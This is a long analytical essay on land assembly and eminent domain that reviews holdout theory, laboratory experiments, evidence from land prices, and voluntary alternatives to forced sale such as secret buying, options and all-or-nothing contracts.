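With three plots, taking is already better than buying. With ten, officials give up on the low offer and pay every owner $150,000, which always works but means raising more money. If owners' values have no upper limit, no offer is guaranteed to satisfy everyone, and Shavell proves that the chance of buying the whole site goes to zero as the number of owners grows. Meanwhile, the average of the owners' values approaches the figure officials expected. If that figure plus the cost of raising the compensation is below what the site is worth, the chance that taking is worthwhile goes to one.

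Taking land can also be better than buying it when there is only one owner, if the project is valuable enough. In one of Shavell's examples, a plot is worth $1 million to the public and either $50,000 or $150,000 to its owner. Officials buying it would offer $150,000 rather than risk a refusal. Taking it for $100,000 would save $5,000 in the cost of raising money, which is a weak reason to use force for a project worth $1 million.

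These results depend on money being costly to raise. If raising it cost nothing, officials could keep increasing their offers until any remaining refusal meant that the project was not worthwhile. Buying would then be better than forcing a sale, however many owners there were. Buying would also be better if officials knew the lowest price each owner would accept, since they could offer exactly that.

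Shavell finds that having a choice of sites does not help enough if the land has to be in one piece and the number of owners is very large, even though no particular owner would have a veto. He compares the problem to tossing a coin and needing a run of heads as long as a tenth of all the tosses. That means two heads in a row in 20 tosses, but 10,000 in a row in 100,000 tosses.

For ordinary projects, having a choice of sites can matter a great deal. If each owner has a 95% chance of accepting, a buyer with ten separate sites to choose from has a 99% chance of completing at least one site of twenty plots. The chance falls to 55% for sites of fifty plots and 6% for sites of a hundred. The case for forced sale is much weaker where the plots can be scattered. An agency that needs any fifth of the land in a region can set a price that about a fifth of the owners will accept, without forcing owners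 who are attached to their land to sell.

Shavell's case for taking large sites is strong if owners' values are independent and officials want what is best for everyone. If a whole neighbourhood is unusually attached to the place, adding more owners does not bring the average down to what officials expect. Shavell suggests that the argument also applies to private developers, but they have different motives. Kominers and Weyl note that developers may know more than officials about what the land is worth to its owners. If developers can force sales at the official price, they will tend to propose projects where that price is below the land's worth to its owners.

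### Judging owners by their conduct

The law professors Lehavi and Licht (2007) consider it very hard to tell an opportunistic holdout from an owner who is simply bargaining. Still, a judge can learn more from some kinds of conduct than from others.

An owner who names a price she would honour shows that she is willing to sell and that her reservation price is no higher than that. It could be exactly that price or much lower.

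A price that rises with each offer is stronger evidence of a strategic refusal. Suppose an owner asks for $150,000 when the buyer offers $120,000, and for $180,000 when he offers $150,000. Her attachment to the house probably did not grow by $30,000 between the two offers. She may have learned from the higher offer that the project is bigger than she thought, but more likely she is finding out how much the buyer will pay. An owner who gradually lowers her price was also asking for more than she needed, but most people selling a house do that. The buyer may be bargaining too, and if his first offer was low, her refusal is weak evidence either way.

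The clearest sign that a refusal is strategic is that the owner bought the plot after the plan leaked. A person who bought last month has had little time to become attached, and a court can see what he paid and when. But this test identifies only speculators, and someone who has lived in her house for forty years can also hold out for money.

An owner who refuses every sum is harder to interpret. Some owners have built their lives around a place in ways that, as the property scholar Eric Claeys argues, we cannot compare with other people's plans. Others are waiting for the next offer. We can tell them apart only when the owner believes an offer is final, because she then gains nothing by refusing a price above the lowest she would accept. A buyer who still needs the plot will find it hard to convince her that an offer is final.

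Edith Macefield's refusal in Seattle comes close to passing this test. In 2006, developers offered her $750,000 for her house in the Ballard neighbourhood, where they planned a shopping mall covering the whole block. When she refused, they raised the offer to $1 million and said they would also help her find a similar home and pay for home care for the rest of her life. She refused again, and they built five-storey walls around three sides of the house. She did not object to the mall, but she was in her eighties and did not want to move. She died at home in 2008.

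Someone who had bluffed and lost would also have ended up behind those walls. But it would be strange for a woman of her age to gamble with an offer of care for life, and she had an ordinary reason for staying, so her refusal was probably sincere. Even so, we know only that she valued staying more than the package. We do not know how much more, or what her corner was worth to the developers, so we cannot tell whether forcing her to sell would have destroyed value.

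Austin Spriggs looks more like a strategic holdout. He and his wife had owned a townhouse in Washington since 1980 and used it as the office of their small architecture firm. Developers began buying property in the area in 2003, and all the neighbours eventually sold. Lehavi and Licht report that Spriggs refused offers of $2 million to $3 million for the building, which was assessed at just under $200,000. An architect can move his office, and for ten times the assessed value he could probably have bought a better one.

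But the assessed value was not his reservation price. According to the president of a pizza chain, Spriggs meant to open a franchise in the townhouse to serve the people who would live and work in the new buildings around it. The developers' project may therefore have made the plot more valuable to him. His refusal of $3 million is consistent with his having planned the franchise all along, but also with his having turned to it after asking for too much.

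In both cities the developers chose to build around the house, so neither owner had a real veto. The projects went ahead, and the harm was the cost of a more awkward design. The famous cases are also a poor guide to how often refusals are sincere, because when an owner holds out for a good price and gets it, the owner sells and no house is left standing to attract attention.

### Whether it is wrong to want a share

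Mises Wire's *Eminent Domain*, an article from a libertarian institute, defends an owner even if a judge could establish that she was holding out for money. It argues that an owner who holds out against a bridge only reduces the profit of the people who would gain from it, whereas someone who charges a million dollars for a drink of water in the desert exploits another person's misfortune. The article adds that even if it were unfair for her to take nearly all the gain, it would not follow that she should get none, because the developer needs her land as much as she needs his project and both contribute to the surplus.

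This is a good answer to people who object to greed, but the economic objection is about lost projects. If each of the two neighbours insists on $40,000 of the $50,000 surplus, the project could cover either demand alone, but together they come to $80,000 and the project fails. A neighbour who was counting on a sale then loses along with the developer, and can reasonably complain whatever we think of the developer's profits.

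The argument about lost projects can justify a forced sale, but not a low price. Lehavi and Licht observe that paying an owner the pre-project market value gives her no share of the value the project adds. A court could give her a share and still stop her from blocking the project. If it set the price at $115,000 for each of the two $100,000 plots, each owner would gain $15,000 and the developer would still gain $20,000.

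## Measuring what holdouts cost: experiments and land prices

A court cannot observe what a plot is worth to its owner, but an experimenter in a laboratory can assign each "owner" a private value and then check whether the offers the owner refused were above or below it. Economists have used such experiments to count strategic and sincere refusals separately and to add up what they cost. Outside the laboratory, they have had to rely mostly on the prices developers pay for land.

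### Two owners, one buyer and five rounds

*Who's holding out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2018) reports the experiment that bears most directly on forced sale. Earlier experiments on holdouts did not give the buyer a power of compulsion with its own costs.

In each negotiation, a buyer needs two plots with different owners. Each plot is worth between 50 and 100 points to its owner. The pair is worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer, and one plot alone is worth nothing to him. Every value within these ranges is equally likely. Everyone knows the ranges, but each person knows only their own exact value. On average, the pair is worth 175 points to the buyer and 150 to the owners together. But in about a third of cases the owners value the land more than the buyer does, so no sale should happen.

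The buyer makes each owner a private offer, which she can only accept or refuse. If either owner refuses, the buyer can try again, for up to five rounds, and each round that ends without a deal cuts everyone's earnings by 5%. An owner who accepts sells only if the other owner also accepts. Contingent contracts like this reduced delay in earlier experiments.

Winn and McCarter ran three versions:

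- **Secure property.** The buyer can only make offers.
- **Substitute plot.** If the two owners do not both accept, the buyer can make an offer for a third plot, which is worth 20% less to him than the pair.
- **Eminent domain.** The buyer can force an owner who has refused to sell. The price is 50 points, the lowest value an owner could have, unless the two of them fight over it. Each can spend points to move the price to 40 or 60, and the chance of winning equals one's share of the total spending.

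The participants were 150 students, who earned money according to their results and completed 45 negotiations in each version. Winn and McCarter called the plots "inputs" and never mentioned eminent domain, so that the students' feelings about it would not affect their choices.

With secure property, the participants lost 18.8% of what they could have earned between them. With eminent domain they lost 19.4%, and with the substitute plot 10.1%. These are the published figures. The working paper, *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016), has slightly different totals but breaks them down by cause:

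| Share of possible earnings lost to | Secure property | Substitute plot | Eminent domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 15.0% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Worthwhile sales that failed | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sales that destroyed value | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Buying the less suitable land | | 2.2% | |
| Fighting over the price | | | 13.7% |
| **Total** | **18.1%** | **11.5%** | **18.6%** |

The power to force a sale removed most of the delay, but the participants then spent almost as much fighting over the price as they had saved. In theory, each should have spent 5 points on a contest. The winner gains 20 points, so if both have spent 5, one more point raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54.5%, which is worth only 0.9 points. In fact, the median buyer and the median owner each spent 10, so two such people would together spend the full 20 points at stake. The buyer also forced at least one sale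 in 44% of negotiations, though in theory he should never have needed to.

Eminent domain also led to over-assembly. The buyers got both plots in 43 of the 45 negotiations, even though about a third of the projects should have been worth less than the land.

The near-tie between secure property and eminent domain depends on the numbers that Winn and McCarter chose. Without the spending on price contests, the loss under eminent domain would have been about 5%. If each round of delay had cost 10% instead of 5%, eminent domain would probably have produced the smaller loss. A wider range of possible prices would have made it perform worse, because people would have had more to fight over. Winn and McCarter consider their range conservative, since the economist Patricia Munch (1976) found prices in eminent domain cases from 28% below her estimate of market value to more than 100% above it. The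 experiment therefore can't settle whether compulsion is better in general, but it does show that the costs of fighting over the price can cancel the savings from a quick sale.

### What counts as a loss

Winn and McCarter calculate these percentages by dividing the loss by everything the participants could have earned, including what the land is worth to owners who keep it, rather than by the assembly surplus alone. With secure property, that total is about 183 points per negotiation. The ranges of values imply that assembly could have added only about 35 of those points on average, even if it happened only when it was worthwhile. The average loss was 33 points, or nearly all of what assembly could have added.

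Some of this apparent failure of voluntary bargaining comes from one rule of the experiment, which applied the penalty for delay to the owners' land as well as to the gains from a deal. An owner who refused all five offers kept her plot but lost a quarter of its value. Real owners may find repeated offers annoying, but their houses do not become a quarter less useful to them as a result.

In about nine of the negotiations under secure property, not selling was the right outcome. If the two plots in these cases were worth around 160 points together, their owners lost roughly 360 points to the rule, out of the 1,237 that participants lost to delay. The rule also gave owners a reason to accept bad offers. Some sold for less than their plots were worth to them, probably to avoid losing more by waiting.

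The fall from 18.1% to 11.5% exaggerates the improvement, because the total for the substitute plot includes the third owner's land, which makes the same loss a smaller percentage. In points, the participants lost slightly more with the substitute (1,589) than without it (1,498). The substitute did help in other ways. The average negotiation took 2.7 rounds instead of 4.2, and the buyer failed to buy in only one of the 32 cases where a sale was worthwhile.

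Winn and McCarter also used a second measure, which compares the result with the worst that could have happened. Participants saved 46% of the points at risk with secure property, 65% with the substitute and 69% with eminent domain, so compulsion did clearly better than secure property. Winn and McCarter think this measure overstates the benefit of eminent domain, because people could have wasted almost everything on price contests, and an ordinary result looks good beside such a bad worst case. That is a fair point, but the first measure has the problem with the owners' land. The finding that eminent domain brought no gain in the laboratory therefore depends on which measure one uses.

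### Who was holding out

With secure property, owners turned down a profitable offer, meaning one above their own value, in 22.6% of cases, compared with 6.7% with the substitute plot and 4.3% with eminent domain. These seem to be percentages of the owners who refused at least one offer. With the substitute plot, for instance, four owners held out strategically, which is 6.7% of 60, although 90 owners took part. So with secure property, more than three-quarters of the owners who refused an offer never refused a profitable one. The others gave up an average of 8.4 points by refusing.

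Many of the refusals were sincere because the offers were low. A buyer who values the pair at 175 points and can make only one offer does best by offering 75 for each plot. Each owner then accepts half the time, so he gets both plots a quarter of the time and gains 25 points when he does. If he offered 60 for each, he would gain 55 points from a sale, but both owners would accept only 4% of the time. The average first offer in the experiment was 58.6, and 60% of final offers were below the best one-off offer.

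Winn and McCarter call this "buyer holdout" and describe it as 2.7 times as common as seller holdout. They think it would be perverse to respond by giving buyers the power to force a sale. But the two percentages measure different things. An owner counts as holding out only if she refuses an offer above her value, while a buyer counts as holding out if he offers less than would have been best for him in a single round, even if the owner accepts. An owner who values her plot at 52 would accept 60, and the buyer would still count as holding out. A low first offer may also be sensible when four more rounds remain.

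The deals that failed give a better comparison. With secure property, nine of the 32 negotiations in which a sale was worthwhile ended without one. In four, no owner had refused a profitable offer, so the buyer hadn't offered enough. In the other five, at least one owner had held out. Low offers and strategic refusals therefore seem to have been about equally important, though nine failures are too few to say much more.

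### What other experiments add

Most earlier experimenters found that owners ask for more than their land is worth to them and usually gain by doing so. Negotiations tend to drag on even when delay is expensive, as the theory of waiting predicts, but they seldom fail altogether. In the experiments with several rounds that Winn and McCarter reviewed, the failure rate averaged 8.7% and ranged from 0% to 41.4%.

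Assembly failed least often in experiments where the buyer had some choice of plots. Cadigan and colleagues (2011) had a buyer negotiate with three owners but need only two of their plots. Each round of delay cost 10% of earnings. All 64 groups reached a deal, in an average of 1.85 rounds. Parente and Winn (2012) also used three owners and two necessary plots, but allowed only one round of offers. Assembly failed in 6 of 768 cases.

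Some of these experiments probably exaggerated how much people hold out. In most of them, owners had a cost of selling instead of a value for keeping their land. They earned nothing if they didn't sell, and could make money only by getting a high price. In one experiment, owners lost nothing by delaying, so they had little reason not to hold out. However, the joined site was always worth more than the separate plots, so a refusal could never be the right outcome.

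Winn and McCarter's experiment also had only two owners, so it cannot test the theorems about large groups, which are the basis of the strongest arguments for compulsion. With secure property, buyers completed 72% of the worthwhile purchases. If the two owners decided independently, each agreed about 85% of the time, and ten such owners would all agree only 19% of the time. This is not a forecast, because a buyer facing ten owners would probably change his offers, but Cadigan and colleagues did find more delay and more failures with more sellers.

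Owners in a laboratory also know that the buyer is their only chance to sell. A real owner may turn down a developer because she expects another to come along in five years. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts point out that such expectations are very hard to create in an experiment. Winn and McCarter's owners also could not form a coalition, or gain from a project without selling to it. *Land-Assembly and Externalities*, which also reports laboratory experiments, treats the possibility of gaining without selling as a source of friction as important as holding out. If a new development raises the price of neighboring houses, an owner may prefer to keep hers and have the project built next door.

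Finally, every laboratory buyer starts a negotiation because the experimenter asked him to, whereas a real developer may avoid a difficult site. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts think a failure rate of about 10% is too low to explain the prices that developers pay for land, and suggest that many developers may be giving up on projects before negotiating.

### What land prices show in Los Angeles

Suppose small plots in a neighbourhood sell for $500,000 each to people who want to tear down the house and build a new one. Two adjoining plots can be joined to make a site for an apartment block. The joined site is worth $1.3 million, and joining the plots costs $50,000 in fees and extra work, so each assembly creates a surplus of $250,000. If developers compete for these sites, they will bid up to $625,000 for each plot, or 25% more than it would fetch on its own.

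This premium should not last, because developers will keep joining plots as long as it is profitable, and the price of large sites will fall as their number grows. Once a joined site is worth only $1.05 million, the surplus has gone, and a plot sells for $500,000 whether or not the buyer plans to combine it with another. If the premium persists, something must be stopping developers from creating more large sites. The owners who receive it may have sold readily and got a good price because owners elsewhere refused to sell.

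Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, looked for such a premium in Los Angeles County. As they explain in an earlier draft, *Sclerosis of the City* (2010), they followed all 2.2 million plots in the county for eleven years, so they could see every case in which plots were combined. To value land without the house, they used teardown sales, in which the buyer demolished the building soon afterwards, because someone who plans to demolish a house is paying for the land. They compared the price per square foot in these sales with that of nearby land that developers bought for assembly.

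Land for assembly sold at a premium of 15 to 40%, depending on the method used to estimate it. As Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts explain, Brooks and Lutz got 34 to 42% when they compared different plots and adjusted for recorded characteristics such as location. They got 15 to 21% when they used repeat sales, which track the price of the same plot over time. This suggests that developers choose plots that are better in ways the records don't capture, and that the lower figures are safer. The published article replaced the 2010 draft's estimate of 50 to 65%.

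In their draft, Brooks and Lutz also found that a plot 10% larger than its neighbours was more likely to end up in an assembly. Without any obstacles, small plots should be the most likely to join, because their owners have the most to gain from being part of a larger site. Developers also paid more per square foot for small plots than for large ones, even within the same site. *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, takes these findings to mean that developers prefer to deal with fewer people and that owners of small plots can hold out for more.

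The value the city is losing depends on both the premium and the number of missing assemblies. In the example, the premium is 25% and the next assembly would create $250,000 of value. If 100 more assemblies would bring the premium steadily down to zero, they would create $125,000 each on average, or $12.5 million in total. If it would take 1,000 assemblies to eliminate the same 25% premium, the total would be $125 million.

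### Premiums elsewhere

Researchers have found similar premiums elsewhere. Cunningham (2013) found that land in successful assemblies in Seattle sold for 18% more. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts report that Fu and colleagues found a premium of 14 to 20% in Hong Kong.

Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts studied sites in Flanders for which developers had permits to build apartments. Plots with a house on them sold for 17% more if they were part of an assembly, but empty plots sold for no more than usual. This difference also appeared between plots on the same site, so it probably isn't only because empty plots tend to be further from the centre, where developers have more sites to choose from. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts suggest that owners of houses have more bargaining power. Alternatively, many of these owners may have been living in the houses and needed more money to leave.

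They also used the permits to check whether developers completed their projects. By 2020, developers had built on 91% of the plots in assembly projects and 94% of those in single-plot projects, and the gap remained about three percentage points after adjusting for location and other differences. This is some of the first evidence from outside the laboratory that assemblies fail more often. The difference is small, but the data exclude projects that developers abandoned before getting a permit. Some plots may have been meant for gardens or parking, which would overstate the failure rate.

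### Zoning could produce the same premium

An economist who looked only at land prices could easily mistake the effects of zoning for a holdout problem. Suppose every owner in a city would sell at a fair price, but the council allows apartment blocks on only a few streets. Large sites on those streets will be scarce and expensive. Developers will pay more for plots there than for similar plots around the corner, and the premium will last as long as the rules do.

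The remedy is to change the zoning. Giving developers the power to force sales would not solve the problem, because the council would still allow the same number of apartment blocks. Forced sales would mainly move the value of the permission to build from landowners to developers.

Brooks and Lutz argue in their draft that bargaining problems are substantial, but they accept that regulation may be part of the explanation and do not rule out an equally large role for it. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts tested one version of the zoning explanation by adjusting for the new building's floor space relative to its land, which partly reflects what the rules allow. The premium hardly changed, which makes zoning a less likely explanation in Flanders but tells us little about Los Angeles.

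Comparing plots within the same site separates bargaining from zoning better, because the same rules usually apply to the whole site. If an owner gets more for a small plot, or for selling last, zoning is probably not the reason. Cunningham found that the premium in Seattle was lower for plots that made up more of the site. In Flanders, plots with houses that covered more than about two-thirds of the site sold for no premium. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts also looked at 285 projects in which the developer bought plots on different dates. The last plot with a house sold for about 9% more than the others, though this result is only borderline significant. They did not find that the premium clearly rose with the number of plots, although the models of Eckart and Strange also predict this.

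### Attachment could produce it too

These patterns are harder to explain by zoning, but they do not show that the owners were holding out strategically. Suppose two owners each need $60,000 more than market value to leave their homes. If the developer pays them that amount, the premium is $200 per square metre for an owner with 300 square metres and $100 for an owner with 600. The owner of the smaller plot seems to have bargained harder, although neither asked for more than her reservation price.

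The owners who most want to stay will tend to refuse early offers and sell last. A higher price for the last plot could therefore be either a reward for waiting or the amount needed to persuade the most reluctant owner.

If attachment explains the whole premium, the developer is paying what the land is worth to the people who live there. In that case there may be no waste, and further assemblies might destroy value. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts tried to test this. In Flanders, owners need an energy certificate to advertise a house for sale, so a house without one was probably not on the market when the developer arrived. Owners who were not planning to move might have higher reservation prices. But houses without certificates were about equally common in both kinds of project, and adjusting for them reduced the premium only from about 18% to 17%. This is useful evidence, though some owners may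 advertise a house they are still attached to, or be happy to leave one they have not advertised.

The best evidence of strategic bargaining might be how a plot's price varies with its position. A developer can often redesign a building to avoid a plot at the edge of the site, as the mall developers in Seattle did with Edith Macefield's house, but a plot in the middle is much harder to avoid. People in the middle of a future building site have no obvious reason to be more attached to their homes, so a higher price for central plots probably reflects bargaining power. Cunningham cautiously reports some evidence of this pattern in Seattle.

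All these prices also come from completed sales, so the premium leaves out the worst cases if the most demanding owners blocked projects entirely. Developers who bought in secret may have paid less than they would have if owners had known about their plans. A low premium could therefore mean that holdouts are rare, that they often block projects, or that buyers conceal their plans well.

### Following the land over a century

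To avoid this problem, researchers can compare places by how people first divided the land rather than by which sales later succeeded. If owners could easily join and split plots, the original boundaries should stop mattering after a few generations.

*From Samurai to Skyscrapers* (Yamasaki, Nakajima and Teshima, 2020) applies this idea to central Tokyo. The estates of the feudal lords came onto the market in 1868, which created large plots in some parts of the city for reasons unrelated to skyscrapers. The paper divides the area into 100-metre squares and follows them into the twenty-first century. The squares with large plots now have more tall buildings and higher land prices. The comparison includes land that nobody managed to assemble, so it captures projects that never started. However, it measures all the costs of joining plots together, not just the cost of holdouts.

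Original boundaries can also leave plots too large. *Initial Land Allocation and Long-Run Land Development* (Satake, 2026) compares districts in Hokkaido, Japan, where the government provided the same infrastructure but initially divided ownership differently. In towns, plots are now inefficiently large in the districts where ownership was originally fragmented, while there is no significant difference in the countryside. Holdouts in land assembly should make plots too small, so this result seems to reflect some other difficulty in changing boundaries. A court should therefore be careful about treating every lasting effect of old boundaries as evidence of holdouts.

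The Boston fire of 1872 is another case where holdouts could be wrongly blamed for holding back development. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston estimated that, ten years later, buildings in the burned area were worth 67% more than they would have been without the fire. This happened even though landowners mostly rebuffed the city's attempts to get land for wider streets, according to a summary of their work (American Economic Association, 2017). The fire removed old buildings all at once, and those buildings seem to have been a large part of what was holding the area back.

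### When a developer points to a premium

A developer who asks a city to force a sale may show that plots in assemblies cost much more than other plots. The city should first check whether the plots are comparable. In Flanders, the average price per square metre was 75% higher for plots in assembly projects than for plots in single-plot projects, mostly because the assembled plots were smaller and closer to the centre. After Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts adjusted for such differences, the average premium across all plots was 8 to 10%. The city should also check whether its own zoning is making large sites scarce. If so, it could change the rules without taking anyone's land.

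Suppose a developer wants plots with a market value of $10 million, and the owners are asking for $12 million. He says the 20% premium proves they are holding out. Even a carefully measured premium from other sites would be little help in judging whether he is right about these owners.

If the site is worth $13 million to him, he can pay what they ask and still gain $1 million. The city therefore needs to force a sale only if the bargaining is likely to collapse or drag on.

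If the site is worth only $11 million to the developer, he cannot pay the premium. But that is only 10% more than the land's market value, and the owners could easily value their homes at more than that. So the less able a developer is to pay the premium, the more carefully the city should check that the project would create a surplus at all.

Judging whether a forced sale is justified requires evidence about the reservation prices of the particular owners. It would help to know, for instance, that eighteen of the twenty owners sold for 5% above market value before they had heard about the project, and that the last two are asking for double. The eighteen sales put an upper limit on what those plots were worth to the people who sold them. They are a weaker guide to what the last two plots are worth to their owners, who may have stayed because they heard about the project or because they least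 wanted to move.

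## Trying voluntary assembly first

The eighteen owners who sold for 5% above market value could not have held out for a share of the project, because they had not heard of it. A buyer can deliberately keep a project secret until he has bought the land. He can also sign contracts that let him walk away, bargain over several sites at once, offer owners a stake, or leave out the plots he cannot get. The holdout argument depends on such methods failing or costing too much, so a city should ask a developer which of them he has tried.

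### Buying in secret

An owner who does not know about a project will ask no more than she would of any buyer. Kelly (2006), in *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law*, describes secret buying as a double-blind system. The owners do not know that anyone is assembling a site, and usually neither do the agents who make the offers, so they cannot tip the owners off. American agency law allows a buyer to hide his identity to keep the price down. Harvard University bought fourteen parcels in Boston this way for $88 million and revealed the purchases in 1997.

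The best-known case is Walt Disney World. In the mid-1960s, Disney's agents bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, for about $5 million, or roughly $185 an acre. Kelly reports that they sometimes paid little more than $100 an acre for huge tracts. In October 1965 the *Orlando Sentinel* named Disney as the buyer, and asking prices nearby rose sharply, but by then Disney had nearly all the land it wanted. If it had still needed 1,000 acres and the price had risen tenfold, those acres would have cost an extra $1.7 million, about a third of what it had spent on the rest.

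James Rouse, a developer of shopping centres, had a harder task in Maryland, where he wanted to build a new town, Columbia, on farmland between Baltimore and Washington. He bought more than 14,000 acres for roughly $1,500 an acre before announcing his plan in October 1963. Ridley (2023), in *On the Problem of Resolving Monopoly Holdouts Without Requiring Eminent Domain*, maps the purchases in four phases. Rouse began with land around Cedar Lane, then built up a core area through straw buyers, people who buy in their own names for someone else. He next bought land to fix the outer boundary, and finally filled in the gaps he could. Several owners never sold, which left holes in the finished map.

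Rouse could build around the plots he failed to buy because his town was made up of separate villages. A leak is much more dangerous to a developer who needs every plot. Suppose he needs twenty plots, each worth $100,000 to its owner and $90,000 on the market, for a site worth $2.4 million to him. Owners who don't know about the plan sell for $105,000. After he has bought ten, a newspaper reveals the plan. If he gives up, he can resell his ten plots for $900,000, a loss of $150,000. The complete site is worth $1.5 million more than that resale value, so he would rather pay up to $150,000 for each of the other ten plots than give up.

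A later leak can be worse for the buyer. If he has already bought fifteen plots, he would lose $225,000 by reselling them, and would pay up to $210,000 for each of the last five. Secrecy therefore has to last until he has every plot he needs.

### Why governments cannot easily copy Disney

Kelly bases a legal rule on secret purchases. If private developers can usually buy in secret, they seldom need the power to force sales. Governments usually do need it, because they have to debate their plans in public, so owners learn of a new road long before anyone makes them an offer. Posner sees no difference between a government and a private firm, since an owner can hold out against either. Kelly replies that only the private firm can keep its plans secret from the owner.

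Secret buying also has an advantage over compulsion even when both would succeed. An owner who would not leave her house for less than $160,000 can turn down an agent's offer of $105,000 and stay. Kelly concludes that secret purchases transfer land if and only if the transfer is worthwhile.

The "only if" is roughly right, but the "if" is too strong. An agent does not know the owner's reservation price and may offer too little, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies. He also cannot easily offer much more, because bidding $150,000 for a $90,000 house would largely give away the secret. Secrecy works best with owners who would sell at ordinary prices and helps little with those most attached to their homes.

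Secrecy is also harder to keep on long projects. If a plan has a 2% chance of leaking each month, it has a 78% chance of staying secret for a year but only a 30% chance of staying secret for five. Deeds are public records in most American counties, and farmers talk to one another. A private developer also needs surveys, loans and permits, each of which involves more people who might leak the plan.

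In *Kelo*, a development corporation acting for the city had publicly planned the use of ninety acres before nine owners refused to sell, so it was too late to buy the land secretly. The majority mentioned the view that private developers can overcome holdouts by negotiating in secret, and the opposing view that compulsion matters most in old, small cities like New London, where land is divided into very small plots. Kelly could answer that private developers should have started earlier and on their own. If courts allow forced sales whenever a plan has become public, developers have little reason to keep their plans secret.

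The state could sometimes buy in secret too, but the risks are greater. An official who knows the route of a new road can tell a friend, who buys a plot for $100,000 and sells it to the state for $150,000. A private company's owners lose their own money if an employee does this, so they have a strong reason to watch for it. Taxpayers have to rely on journalists, auditors and opposition politicians, who can't examine a purchase they don't know about. Secrecy would also prevent residents from objecting to the road until the state had bought the land.

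This is a good reason for governments not to copy Disney, but it does not mean they must force sales, because most of the other voluntary methods work without secrecy.

### Keeping the freedom to walk away

The developer with ten plots was in trouble because he had already paid for them. He could have bought options instead. An option is a contract that lets a buyer purchase land at a fixed price before a certain date, without obliging him to.

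Suppose he pays $2,000 each for ten options to buy at $110,000. If the plan leaks now, he can walk away and lose only $20,000. Buying the ten plots would take $1.1 million, leaving $1.3 million of the site's value, so he will pay no more than $130,000 for each of the others, compared with $150,000 under outright purchase. Options weaken the remaining owners' bargaining position, but each owner can still stop the project, and it would fail if all ten asked for $140,000.

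Options also expire. If the developer needs three years to get planning permission and his options last only one, the first ten owners can ask for more when he comes back to renew them. Longer options cost more, and asking for one may suggest to owners that a large project is planned.

All-or-nothing contracts deal more directly with owners' wish to sell last. The developer offers every owner the same price, and no sale takes effect unless they all sign. Signing early no longer gives later signers more bargaining power, because the developer will have bought no land if the deal fails. Winn and McCarter note that such contracts reduced delay in laboratory experiments.

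The buyer can also promise that if any owner gets more, they all will. At $115,000 a plot, the twenty plots cost $2.3 million and he keeps $100,000. If one owner demands $125,000, giving in would mean paying all twenty owners $10,000 more. That would cost him $200,000, and the site would no longer be worth buying. The owner can work this out, so she has little reason to bluff.

But suppose she is not bluffing and would not move for less than $125,000. The project would still create a surplus of $375,000 after counting her attachment, but the developer's promise stops him from paying her the extra $10,000. The contract defeats strategic holdouts, but it also lets the project fail when an owner's refusal is sincere. It therefore works best when owners have similar reasons for keeping their land, as investors with empty lots do, and worst on a street of family homes.

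### Bargaining over more than one site

Kelly points out that a strategic holdout is often impossible because the buyer can go elsewhere. The laboratory results on substitute plots support this. For example, a pipeline company might choose between a northern route and a southern one that would cost $300,000 more to build. If the southern owners would accept $1 million in total, the northern owners cannot get more than $1.3 million between them. The company does not need to hide anything and may even gain by telling each group about the other.

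This works only while both routes remain possible. Once the company has dug half the northern trench, an owner in its path can ask for far more than her share of $300,000. A careful company would hold options along both routes until it had a complete set on one, though it would pay for options and surveys it never used.

Sometimes only one site is suitable. Kelly gives the example of a town with a single hill high enough for a mobile phone tower. He also mentions that a city's subsidies can deprive buyers of alternatives. If New London will subsidize a project only in New London, landowners there face less competition from land for sale in the next town. The city has then helped create the holdout problem, and could reduce it by offering the same subsidy for several sites.

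### Offering a stake and building around

An owner who takes a share of the profits has a reason to want the project finished. Suppose each of the twenty owners gets $100,000 plus 3% of the $400,000 surplus, which comes to $12,000. If a delay halves the surplus, each owner loses $6,000, whereas an owner paid a fixed sum in cash would lose nothing.

This works only if she accepts the share offered. She can demand 10%, and twenty owners cannot each have 10%. Owners also have to trust the developer's accounts and bear some of the risk, which may not appeal to a retired couple who need the money for another house.

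Other benefits make selling less painful. A buyer might let an elderly owner stay for life, lease a farm back to the farmer, or swap the farm for better land nearby. These offers are meant for owners whose refusal is sincere, and they may cost the buyer much less than they are worth to the owner.

Ridley interviewed officials who bought land for expansion projects at four public universities, and concludes that mutually beneficial bargains can overcome holdouts without eminent domain. The interviews show that this is possible but not how often it works, because Ridley was looking for people who had succeeded, although he includes a counterexample from Norwood, Ohio. Public universities may also be able to condemn land, and if the owners knew that, their agreement is weaker evidence for purely voluntary methods.

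If all else fails, the buyer can leave the plot out. Sheraton built a hotel on Canal Street in New Orleans around an old drugstore whose owner would not sell, leaving a notch in the base of the tower. His heirs apparently sold after he died, and the company filled in the notch.

Being able to build around a plot limits what its owner can demand. If leaving her plot out would cost the developer $130,000 in redesign and lost space, he will pay at most $130,000 for it. An owner who would accept $110,000 can gain up to $20,000 by selling. One who would not leave for less than $160,000 will stay, and forcing her to sell would be a mistake because the plot is worth more to her than to the developer.

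### Roads, railways and pipelines

These methods look least promising for roads, which need an unbroken strip of land. Yet Benson, who denies that holdouts gave rise to eminent domain, thinks people exaggerate the holdout problem even for roads.

The long history of private road building offers some support for voluntary assembly. In the early nineteenth century, American states chartered hundreds of turnpike companies, which built roads and charged tolls. People who lived along the route bought many of the shares. Dividends were usually poor, but a road brought trade and raised the value of nearby land, so an owner might give up a strip of her farm willingly. She stood to lose these benefits if the road wasn't built, unlike the last seller in the usual holdout story, who has nothing to lose by asking for more.

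The turnpike companies' charters often gave them power to take land, so we can't tell from the roads they built how many they would have built without it. This weakens the history as evidence for Benson. A modern motorway also differs from a turnpike, because a farmer could reach the turnpike from her gate, whereas a motorway may cut her farm in two and have its nearest junction ten miles away.

Walter Block goes further and argues that nobody ever needs the power to force a sale. He says most owners will sell at a good price because it is in their interest, and a builder can go over, under or around the rest. He adds that an owner who stops a road completely earns nothing from it. That is true, but owners in Cournot's account still ask for too much, even though they also earn nothing when they price the buyer out.

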